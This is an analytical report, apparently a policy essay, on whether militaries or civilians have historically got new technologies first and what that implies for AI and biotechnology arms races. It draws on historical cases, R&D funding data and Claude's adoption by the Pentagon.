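# Whether Armed Forces Get Transformative AI and Biotechnology First, and How This Shapes Arms Races

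## What it means for a military to get a technology first

The United States government built the atomic bomb in secret, and its armed forces had the weapon before any company or member of the public could use nuclear energy. By contrast, companies sold electric light and power to factories and homes while armies and navies spent decades working out how to use electricity. It is still unclear whether artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology will reach armed forces first, as nuclear energy did, or businesses and the public first, as electricity did. The answer affects how rival states compete and how much risk they accept in doing so.

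At first glance, AI and biotechnology both resemble electricity in that private companies do much of the work of developing them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a contrast Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023 between nuclear weapons, whose development governments led, and AI, which private companies are driving. The private sector also does most of the innovating in biotechnology, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). But the builder of a technology is not always the first to benefit much from it, and an army that obtains it early may do little with it for years.

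### Four meanings of "first"

A military can "get" a technology first in four different senses. Invention is when someone makes the technology work. Access means being able to use it at all, whether by building, buying or stealing it. Fielding means that trained units have it in working use. Skilled use comes later, when a force has changed its tactics and organisation enough to get most of the benefit. A military lead is the time between one side fielding a capability and its rival fielding it, so a state can invent a technology without having a lead.

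One military can invent a technology and another can be first to use it well, as happened with the aircraft carrier. According to Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the British navy invented the carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and worked out that a carrier was a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, even though the idea was widely known.

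With AI, people most often confuse access with fielding. In *Engines of Power*, a study of how electricity changed armed forces, Ding and Dafoe (2021) do not count a military's purchase of a single dynamo as adoption, because one generator does not change how the military fights. A similar case arose in June 2026. Defense One (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, had obtained full access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. About a week later, the White House had still not set clear parameters for the model's use.

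Horowitz reads the research as showing that a new technology's effect on world politics depends much more on how governments and organisations adopt it than on the technology itself. His historical evidence is strong, but it comes from machines that people had to learn to operate. It is much less clear whether the finding applies to an AI system that could do part of the adapting itself.

### Orders of arrival

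Getting a technology first usually means being able to use it first. In a military-first order, a state's armed forces or military intelligence can use a technology before companies and the public can. In a civilian-first order, companies or the public can use it before any military. With broad access, many states, companies and individuals can use it at roughly the same time, as when a developer publishes an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

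AI has made a fourth order prominent, in which the company that develops a technology has it before its own government does. This resembles civilian-first, except that the public does not have the technology either. Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, its report on tests of the model, that its staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. In April Anthropic released the model to a small number of partners for cyber defence. On 19 April Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, was among the roughly 40 organisations with access. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported two days later that CISA did not have access.

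Less than eight weeks passed between the developer's first internal use and the first report of use by a military agency. The true gap may have been shorter, because Anthropic also gave the model to government testers and Axios did not report when the NSA received it. Calling the whole episode "civilian-first" would be true but would leave out most of what happened, so such labels work best for comparing two organizations at a time. Anthropic was ahead of the NSA, and the NSA was ahead of CISA, while some large companies had access alongside the NSA.

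The NSA counts as military even though its business is signals and codes. It belongs to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025), and NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* page describes it as a combat support agency whose staff deploy to hostile areas to help troops on the front lines. Its director also heads US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, and the two share a base at Fort Meade in Maryland, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. An AI model at the NSA that finds software flaws is therefore organisationally close to the people who would use it to attack. But Axios could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and other organisations with access were mostly scanning their own networks for weaknesses. The episode is evidence that the military got early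 access to the model, but it provides little evidence about fielding.

Historically, none of these orders has clearly been the usual one. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used past innovations to estimate how often the US government controlled the first version. The government controlled 38% of the innovations that cost a billion dollars or more and 24% of the cheaper ones. After adjusting for cost and geopolitical tension, the post estimates a chance of about 30% that the government will control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The samples are small, and one reader objected that the post applied "government control" poorly. The post also counts innovations by who ran their development, so it leaves out cases where a government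 gets early use of something a company built.

### What counts as transformative

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under its longer definition, a system can qualify in any of several ways. It might do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that drives such a transition. It might perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Or it might be a surveillance system, an autonomous weapon or another AI-centred technology that drives the transition directly. None of these requires a humanlike mind, and because weapons can qualify, transformative AI could begin in a military laboratory.

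Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found such definitions too vague and proposed a scale. Every level involves "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. The levels differ in how broad and extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI permanently alters one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. Transformative AI alters most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition is the common one and the one that matters most to rival states. It belongs at the top of this scale because it refers to AI able to change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did.

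That bar is too high to be useful for biotechnology, because an engineered disease could change warfare permanently without adding anything to economic output. The narrow level fits better, so biotechnology counts as transformative if it irreversibly changes even one domain as important as war or medicine. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) describes biotechnology as a set of disciplines and techniques for engineering living things, with uses in medicine, agriculture and manufacturing. Its effects could still be very broad. *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, from the think tank CSIS, says that biotechnology, especially in combination with AI, could revolutionise sectors from defence and energy to farming.

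Whether civilians or armed forces get a biotechnology first also depends on the type. Biotechnology includes weapons, such as engineered pathogens; defences, such as vaccines and sensors that detect outbreaks; and human enhancement, which makes healthy people stronger, more alert or harder to exhaust. A drug company can sell vaccines to hospitals but has no lawful market for pathogens as weapons. Enhancement might come from a commercial clinic or a special forces programme. In the same country, civilians could plausibly get new vaccines first and the military could get biological weapons first, if the country built any.

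### General-purpose and dual-use technologies

Electricity has a much broader range of uses than the atomic bomb. Economists call a technology used across most of the economy a general-purpose technology. According to Ding and Dafoe, such a technology also has great room for continual improvement, a wide variety of uses and users, and strong links with other technologies that must change before the benefits appear. Screws don't qualify because almost every industry uses them for the same purpose, to fasten things together. Electricity does qualify, and its benefits in factories depended on changes to the rest of the plant. Factories gained little energy efficiency from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

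Dual use is a looser idea: a technology is dual-use if it has both commercial and military applications. All general-purpose technologies are dual-use, Ding and Dafoe point out, but the reverse does not hold. Aircraft serve airlines and air forces without spreading through the rest of the economy as electricity did. (Writers on computer security also use "dual-use" for a skill that serves both defence and attack, which is what Anthropic meant when it applied the word to Mythos Preview's hacking abilities.)

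The distinction affects who gets a technology first, because civilians have far more uses for a general-purpose technology than armies do. Ding and Dafoe conclude that development of such a technology gathers momentum in the civilian economy and that armed forces must draw on that economy for talent and ideas. Horowitz agrees that AI is more like electricity than a missile, but he allows that its most important military uses may have no civilian counterpart and may come from defence research. If so, armed forces could be the first to get the applications that decide wars, even if civilians get AI as a whole first.

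### What makes a competition a race

Two states are racing when each speeds up because of the other, so the test is whether either would slow down if its rival stopped. Heavy spending on AI by both does not by itself show that they are racing. In biotechnology, a commission set up by the US Congress was open about its competitive motive. The National Law Review reports that the commission's April 2025 recommendations had two stated aims, to get ahead of China in the field and to hold China back.

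*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more comparable nations raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10% and sometimes as high as 25%. Scharre found nothing like that in AI. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He thought countries might well be in a technology race to adopt AI across their economies, but he saw a security dilemma between their militaries, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

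Scharre's figures are out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the year before (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026). The request included $54.6 billion for a single office that tests drones and other autonomous systems, up from $225.9 million the previous year. Growth of 42% would exceed Wallace's threshold at any plausible rate of inflation, so Scharre's argument from low spending has lost most of its force for the United States. This does not prove that an arms race exists, because Congress may appropriate less than the Pentagon requested, and one country's budget cannot show that two countries are raising their spending in response to each other.

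Colin Gray, whose 1971 definition of an arms race many scholars adopted, concluded 25 years later that nobody could usefully separate the idea from ordinary strategic rivalry, according to War on the Rocks. This makes arms races very hard to prove or measure, since military budgets rise for many reasons at once. Another objection, made in Lawfare, is that "race" implies a finish line and AI has none. Rivals can spur each other to move faster without a finish line, but those who believe in one will try harder. Some writers do believe in one. They expect the first state with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.

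A race also needs at least two competitors, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, despite what American politicians assume. The competitors do not have to be states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which races broke out between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Direct races between states occurred in a large minority of games and often required governments to nationalise AI development, because the companies were ahead in research.

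### Why the order might matter

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may overtake the state that started it, the race may set off a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. Whether armed forces get the technology first could affect all three. It could change the number of racers, since a technology that only armed forces hold may have two or three serious contenders, while a commercial one may have dozens. It could also change how much each side knows about the others, because armies hide their progress more than companies with products to sell, and AI is already harder to count than planes or missiles. Rivals might be more hostile if a weapons programme looks more threatening to them than a software industry. The time available for caution could change too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026)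 reports a two-player experiment in which falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. These effects could work against each other, since a military that got far ahead in secret might have more time to be careful but also frighten its rivals more.

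## How past technologies reached armies and civilians

The table below covers ten technologies. Armed forces or intelligence agencies had five of them first, and civilians had the other five. The even split doesn't show which order is more common, because these are famous examples of each order, not a random sample. But the cases give some idea of how long the gaps between the two groups last and what causes them. Seven of the ten gaps were six years or less.

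The dates mark the earliest well-documented use, except in the two cryptography rows, where they mark when people first knew of a method.

| Technology | Armed forces or intelligence agencies | Companies or the public | Who was first, and by how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 1945: the US tests the atomic bomb and uses it on Japan | 1954: the Obninsk power station in the Soviet Union supplies a grid | Military, 9 years |
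| Public-key cryptography | 1973: a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, finds a working method | 1977: three MIT researchers find the same method | Intelligence, 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Mid-1970s: the NSA knows the technique | 1990: two Israeli academics present it | Intelligence, about 15 years |
| Satellite navigation | 1964: Transit enters service with the US Navy | 1967: the US government opens Transit to civilians | Military, 3 years |
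| Integrated circuits | 1961: the US Air Force receives a small test computer | 1964: Zenith sells a hearing aid with a chip in it | Military, 3 years |
| Electricity (telegraph) | 1855: armies use it in the Crimean War | 1839: the Great Western Railway uses it in England | Civilian, 16 years |
| Radio | 1900: the British fleet installs sets | 1898: Marconi reports a yacht race for a Dublin newspaper | Civilian, 2 years |
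| Aeroplane | 1909: the US Army accepts a Wright aircraft | 1903: the Wright brothers fly | Civilian, 6 years |
| Small camera drones | 2014: Ukrainian volunteers fly them for army units | 2013: the Chinese company DJI sells the first Phantom | Civilian, about 1 year |
| Deep learning | 2017: the Pentagon starts Project Maven | 2012: Google uses it for speech recognition on phones | Civilian, 5 years |

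Several rows would change with a different starting point. The electricity row uses dates for the telegraph, the first electrical device with many paying customers. Starting with electric power instead would make military and civilian use nearly simultaneous. Ding and Dafoe date the dynamo to 1871, and French forces used searchlights against the Prussians during the siege of Paris, which began in 1870. The aeroplane row counts the Wright brothers' own flights as civilian use. If it counted only aeroplanes bought for regular work, armies would come first, since the first scheduled passenger airline did not open until January 1914.

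### The atomic bomb

The basic science behind the atomic bomb was public. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938 and published the result the next month. Physicists in several countries quickly saw that a bomb might be possible. In 1940 scientists in the United States began to withhold their papers on fission. Although this protected their methods, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had vanished from Western journals, inferred that a secret project was under way, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

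The cost of finding out which methods worked kept others from building an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build one, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. No company had a reason to spend that much on a product with one possible customer, and no other country at war was able or willing to spend as much.

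The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of an American design, in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American programme. Britain followed in October 1952, France in February 1960, China in October 1964, India in May 1974, Pakistan in May 1998 and North Korea in October 2006. Israel has never acknowledged a test, but most outside experts believe it had a bomb by the late 1960s.

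These dates are a poor measure of how hard the bomb was to build. Sweden had a serious weapons programme and gave it up, and West Germany and Japan had the industry to build bombs but chose American protection. The long gap between China and India partly reflects decisions not to try. The Soviet Union took four years, which is better evidence of how fast a determined rival can follow, although espionage sped up its work.

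The nine-year civilian delay had legal as well as technical causes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on fissile material, and American companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. If medical uses count, the delay was only about a year, because the government's laboratory at Oak Ridge began shipping radioactive isotopes to hospitals and researchers in August 1946.

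### Secret discoveries in cryptography

The two cryptography cases cost almost nothing by comparison. With an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver must share a secret key before they can communicate. Public-key cryptography removes that need because anyone can lock a message with a key that the recipient has published, but only the recipient can unlock it. James Ellis at GCHQ described the idea in 1970 without knowing how to make it work. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, solved the problem in an evening. His method used two large prime numbers, which are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product.

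Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 without knowing of Ellis's work. The next year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ did not make its work public until December 1997. By then companies were using public-key cryptography to protect credit card payments on the web.

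GCHQ apparently gained very little from discovering RSA-style public-key encryption four years before civilian researchers did. There is no public evidence that it fielded the method before civilians. The computers of 1973 were too slow to make it practical for most purposes, and the agency had less need for it than strangers communicating over a network would have.

The NSA benefited more from its secret. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977. IBM's designers had discovered a powerful way of breaking ciphers, now known as differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences in the output that appear more often than they would by chance, which reveal information about the key. The designers chose the cipher's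 internal tables to resist the attack, and after discussions with the NSA they kept their reasons secret.

Outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in DES's substitution tables. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack known as differential cryptanalysis, presented it in 1990 and found that DES was unusually resistant to it. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, confirmed in 1994 that this was deliberate. Civilians had therefore used a cipher protected against the attack for 13 years before the attack became public. During that time the NSA could try it on other countries' ciphers, although nobody outside the agency knows how much it gained from this. IBM also kept the secret throughout, so the NSA had no lead over the company.

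### Satellite navigation and integrated circuits

Satellite navigation started with the US Navy's missile submarines, which had to know their position to aim. Transit, the Navy's first navigation satellite system, entered service in 1964, and the government opened it to civilian ships three years later. Shipping companies would have welcomed such a system earlier, but no company was going to launch a fleet of satellites without a way to charge everyone who picked up the signal.

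With its successor, the Global Positioning System (GPS), the Pentagon tried to stay ahead of civilians who already had access. From 1990 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, leaving errors of up to about 100 metres. The policy worked badly. During the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon had too few military receivers, so many troops carried commercial ones, and it had to switch off the degradation for their sake. Later the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that let ships cancel most of the error. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000.

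Companies invented the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments built one in 1958, and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor devised a version in 1959 that was easier to manufacture. The invention wasn't secret, but early chips cost too much for ordinary products. According to the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the semiconductor industry, the average price was $50 in 1962, when the government bought the entire output. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33 and the government's share to 37%.

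The two biggest early customers for integrated circuits were the programmes that built the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo guidance computer. Apollo was a civilian programme, so the military deserves only part of the credit it usually gets. The case is still useful for thinking about AI, because the technology went from the company that invented it to government buyers before it reached the public, and government orders helped bring the price down for everyone else.

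### Where civilians came first

The US Army turned down the Wright brothers' offer of their aeroplane twice in 1905. In October its Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it would take no action until someone produced a machine that could fly level with a person aboard, although Wilbur Wright had flown 24 miles without landing earlier that month. The Board had reason to be wary, because it had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 for a flying machine that crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. The Wrights also made a sale harder by refusing to show their machine to buyers before signing a contract. The Army finally ordered one in February 1908.

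Civilians had radio only about two years before the military did. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, Guglielmo Marconi's company was sending messages for paying customers by 1898, and the British navy began equipping ships in 1900. The US Navy was slower. It could have had radio in 1899 but, Ding and Dafoe report, took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea, since a captain with a radio had to take orders from people on land. Even Bradley Fiske, an inventor who did as much as anyone to electrify the American fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

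Small drones reached soldiers even faster, because soldiers and volunteers could buy them in shops. By 2017 many US Army units were flying DJI drones, and the Army ordered them to stop on security grounds. Armed forces had already used larger drones for decades, so civilians were first only with cheap camera drones.

Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took longer to reach the armed forces. In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google was already using deep learning to recognise speech on phones. The Pentagon's first prominent attempt to field the technique came five years later with Project Maven, which used it to find objects in drone video. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, quotes the deputy defence secretary's memo setting up the project, which argued that the Pentagon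 had to integrate AI and machine learning more effectively to keep its advantages. Five years is an upper limit on the gap, since an intelligence agency could have been using deep learning secretly before then.

### What separates the two groups

The existence of a civilian market is a better guide to whether governments or civilians got a technology first than its cost or who paid for the research. Railways wanted the telegraph and hobbyists wanted drones, while nobody outside government had a use for an atomic bomb. The Wright brothers are an exception, because they had hardly any prospective customers except governments, yet they flew six years before the US Army had an aeroplane. Cost does not separate the cases, since governments were first to have both the bomb, which cost $2 billion, and public-key cryptography, which a mathematician worked out in an evening. The source of funding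 doesn't either, since companies paid for much of the work on the integrated circuit and the military still got it before consumers did.

Militaries and intelligence agencies seem to get a technology first in two main ways. Sometimes a few people can discover something and keep it secret. That advantage lasts until someone else has the same idea, which took four years for public-key cryptography and about fifteen for differential cryptanalysis. In other cases, only a state will pay for the early versions, and its advantage lasts until production gets cheaper or it decides to share. The atomic bomb was both secret and expensive, and American law then kept companies out of nuclear technology for longer.

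Without either of these, civilians usually get a technology first, and how far the military falls behind depends mostly on the military itself. The British and American navies could buy radio at about the same time, but the British navy took it seriously much sooner.

Price favoured the military with early chips but does not with frontier AI models, because companies have large markets to sell to and can pay for the research themselves. The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. A better training method might be easy to hide, as Cocks's method was, but the people most likely to find one now work for companies, and a company that hides a discovery from its competitors will not necessarily share it with the Pentagon.

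### Who pays for research

The US military had much more influence over new technology when it paid for more of the research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021), American defence spending on research and development fell from 36% of the global total in 1960 to 3.1% in 2019.

The latest figures are similar. NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), from the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering, puts world R&D spending at $3.48 trillion in 2024. NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* gives $97.9 billion for the Pentagon that fiscal year, or about 2.8% of the world total. A wider measure, which includes testing and upgrades to systems already in service, gives $144.4 billion, or about 4.1%. Comparisons with 1960 are rough because the government narrowed its definition of development in 2016.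 The survey of federal spending also leaves out the CIA and the NSA, two of the agencies most likely to do secret research.

The drop came from faster growth elsewhere, not from cuts. The Congressional Research Service found that between 1960 and 2019, federal R&D spending more than doubled after inflation, while US business R&D spending grew to more than 15 times its earlier level and other countries' spending also grew quickly. Within the federal budget, civilian research grew faster than defence research. War on the Rocks puts defence at about 85% of federal R&D in the Sputnik era and roughly 49% now, and attributes the change mainly to growth in medical research. The Pentagon is still the dominant federal funder of engineering research.

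American companies spent $65 billion on AI research and $136 billion on biotechnology research in 2023, according to NCSES. The Pentagon spent $85.5 billion on R&D of all kinds that fiscal year.

A proposed budget increase would still leave the Pentagon's share of world R&D spending far below its 1960 level. The think tank ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026) reports that President Trump's request for fiscal year 2027 would raise defence R&D by nearly 80%. Applied to the 2024 figures, an increase of that size would bring the Pentagon's share to between 5% and 7.5%. Much of the new money would go to development and late-stage testing, while the Pentagon's basic research would fall by 9% and its applied research by 15%. Because this budget favours building weapons from existing knowledge, it is unlikely to put the military first to a new scientific discovery.

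However, a small share of world spending does not rule out another secret project. The Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion in today's money, roughly a third of what the Pentagon spent on R&D in 2024. The United States could easily afford a programme of that size, but in AI and biotechnology it would now have to compete with companies that spend more than that every year.

### Electricity and slow military change

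Being the first to use a technology as broad as electricity may not be what matters most. Ding and Dafoe call the changes that such a technology causes in armed forces a "general-purpose military transformation". They expect that, unlike the effects of a new weapon, this transformation will come from many applications together, strengthen armies indirectly by making factories more productive, and take decades.

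Their history of electricity fits this well. People in the 1890s expected electric rays that would destroy armies. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and a way to aim and fire all of a battleship's guns from one place. In American factories, electric motors rose from less than 5% of installed horsepower in 1899 to 55% in 1919, which helped make mass production possible. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Cheap electricity was an important cause of that surge, though only one of several.

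The delays were long even for the leaders. The British navy first put radio on its ships in 1900 and had only a patchy global network by 1914. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Radar, perhaps the most important military use of electricity, did not matter in war until the 1940s, though it depended on a property of radio waves that Hertz had discovered in 1888. The British army set up a corps in 1942 to maintain its electrical and mechanical equipment, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 people.

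This leads Ding and Dafoe to propose the industrial dependency hypothesis: a general-purpose technology gives the greatest advantage to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. The hypothesis contradicts the common view that commercial technologies spread quickly and so narrow the gaps between armies, which they attribute to Daniel Drezner and in part to Horowitz.

Russia is their test case. Its military jammed Japanese radio in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare, and had some of the best electrically detonated mines in the world. The military also paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians also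 lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could follow their plans. Germany took about 100,000 prisoners in the battle.

To test whether Russia failed simply because it was poor or its army was badly run, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which were new at the same time but had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and some classes as good as any abroad. Ding and Dafoe take this as evidence that Russia's particular problem was its weak electrical industry.

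The comparison is clever but imperfect. Russian submarines depended on German engines, and the shortage became obvious when war cut off the supply. Submarines also need far fewer trained people than a signals network for a whole army, so a poor country with a small educated class might do better at submarines than at signals even with a sound electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe accept that one case supports only a limited generalization.

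They date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and suggest that, if AI follows electricity's schedule, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. That timeline looks very slow today. They also expect a large supply of ordinary AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers, because armed forces will need people to adapt general models to thousands of particular jobs.

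AI could start to matter in war before the 2050s, just as electricity had decisive military uses long before the whole transformation was over. British radio intelligence was tracking German submarines by the First World War, less than two decades after the fleet got its first sets. The delay is also counted from laboratory discoveries that civilians, too, took years to exploit. Ding and Dafoe themselves mention evidence that productivity gains from new general-purpose technologies have come sooner over time. Their narrower point still holds, that rapid progress in a technology does not guarantee rapid adoption by armed forces.

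### Leung on where a technology starts

Leung studied how the relationship between the US government, companies and researchers changed in aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In her model, each technology goes through similar stages. The state pays for much of the early research, companies take over as the technology becomes profitable, and the state then depends on those companies while trying to stop them from selling to its adversaries.

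The funding part of the model held in all three cases. Aerospace companies and private investors filled part of the gap when defence budgets shrank after the Cold War. Biotechnology companies quickly outspent the government after a 1980 Supreme Court decision allowed patents on engineered organisms. The shift was less sharp in cryptography, where early research was cheap. The government responded to its loss of control by restricting exports, and in cryptography the NSA also pressed researchers to withdraw papers and lobbied for weaker encryption standards.

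Leung calls aerospace and cryptography "defense-first" and biotechnology "civilian-first". Her terms describe where a technology originated and what the state wanted from it, which is not quite the same as who could use it first. Her history of aerospace begins in 1957, with the space race. Aerospace would have looked much more civilian if she had begun with the Wright brothers. She counts cryptography as defense-first because the NSA had long worked on it in secret, although academics founded the modern field independently.

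Leung found that a technology's origins affected the government's priorities. The government put security first for aerospace and cryptography, but it put economic growth first for biotechnology until fears of bioterrorism grew. It seems plausible that governments also try harder to stop the spread of technologies that began in defence, but Leung judged three cases too few to test this properly.

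The state's access to a technology also depended on how much the industry needed the government as a customer. Aerospace companies depended on government contracts, so the state had assured access to their best work even after it stopped leading the research. Biotechnology and cryptography companies got little of their revenue from the government, so they had more freedom to refuse to work with it. For AI, Leung predicted that the state's ability and desire to control the technology would grow, that companies would come under more pressure to serve national security, and that researchers would lose influence. This implies that the military would find ways to get AI, but not that it would get it first.

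### Allen and Chan on nuclear weapons, aircraft and cyberattack

In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), written for the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan assessed how well the American government had managed four earlier technologies: nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber capabilities and biotechnology. They compared the technologies by destructive power, cost, complexity, civilian usefulness and how hard each was to monitor. They then judged the government by whether it had kept America's technological lead, supported peaceful uses and reduced the risk of catastrophe.

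Allen and Chan drew their main warning about restraint from aircraft. An international declaration in 1899 banned dropping explosives from balloons and similar craft, but it did not prevent air warfare in the First World War. They expected AI to be about as hard for militaries to resist. Their warning about trade came from the Rolls-Royce jet engines that Britain sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied the engines for the MiG-15 fighter, which then fought Western forces in Korea. Stealth aircraft were a more encouraging example, because targeted military research gave the United States an advantage that lasted for decades.

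Nuclear weapons and cyberattacks differ on almost every trait that Allen and Chan compared. A bomb needs large plants and scarce material, which rivals can sometimes detect. A cyberattack may need only skilled people and ordinary computers, so a state is much less likely to be the only one capable of it. Allen and Chan thought AI would be highly destructive and expensive to develop at the frontier, but potentially cheap to copy and use. On that view, a rich country's army could get the best systems early but would not keep them to itself for long.

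Allen and Chan disagree with Ding and Dafoe about how quickly armed forces will adopt AI. Allen and Chan thought AI's likely progress over the following 10 to 20 years should already make the Pentagon reconsider its spending on ships and aircraft. Ding and Dafoe quote this as an example of mistaking fast technical progress for fast military adoption. But the two positions are closer than they look, because an aircraft carrier can serve for 50 years. A planner who expected AI to transform naval warfare only in the 2050s would still have good reason to hesitate before ordering one.

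Neither Allen and Chan nor Leung provides a base rate for armed forces getting a technology before civilians. They chose technologies that turned out to be important, looked mostly at the United States, and studied how governments behaved rather than who got each technology first.

### How far to trust the sample

Secret successes become public late, so any such list probably has too few military-first cases. GCHQ waited 27 years to reveal Ellis's idea, and the public learned about the design of DES roughly 20 years later. Until the 1970s, historians of computing could not include Colossus, the electronic machine British codebreakers used from 1944, and usually credited a later American computer. If 20 years is a typical delay, a secret discovery made after about 2006, a period that covers all of modern deep learning, would probably still be missing today. The five-year civilian lead in the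 table is therefore less certain than the nine-year military lead in nuclear fission.

People also forget military projects that failed, such as Langley's flying machine. The US government spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on an aircraft with a nuclear engine, which never flew under nuclear power. In AI, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme from 1983 to 1993. DARPA wanted self-driving vehicles for the army and a computerised assistant for fighter pilots, but the programme fell well short of what the agency had promised. Leaving out these failures makes a large military programme look like a more reliable way to get a technology first than it is, though it does not change which side was first to the technologies that worked.

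Famous cases also distort the picture because they are often famous partly for being extreme. The atomic bomb was expensive, secret, useless to civilians and immediately decisive, and hardly any other technology has been all of these at once. Jet engines are a more ordinary case, though they are rarely used as a model. Britain and Germany had jet fighters in combat in 1944, and the first jet airliner began carrying paying passengers eight years later, in 1952. A longer list with more cases like this would probably contain more technologies that reached armies first, but few that gave one country anything like the American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

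## Why commercial AI reaches armed forces late

Deep learning took up to five years to get from commercial phones to the Pentagon's Project Maven. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now reach the Pentagon faster. In 2026 the Pentagon gave its staff one of Google's newest models about eight weeks after commercial customers got it. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT arrived later than planned and ran on a model that OpenAI had already replaced. Both were for unclassified work, mostly in offices. Models have usually taken longer to reach classified networks, and there is much less evidence that fighting units have changed how they work.

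### Claude's route into the Pentagon

Anthropic's model Claude has the best-documented route into the armed forces, because a lawsuit put many of the dates on record. Anthropic released the first version in March 2023. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic needed a Top Secret facility clearance to support classified projects itself, and the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before granting one.

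Anthropic reached classified users sooner by going through partners. In November 2024 it announced that Palantir, a defence software company already approved to handle secret data, would offer Claude within its software. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through partners in March 2025. Secret work therefore began before Claude was authorised for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025 and before Anthropic signed its own agreement with the Pentagon in July.

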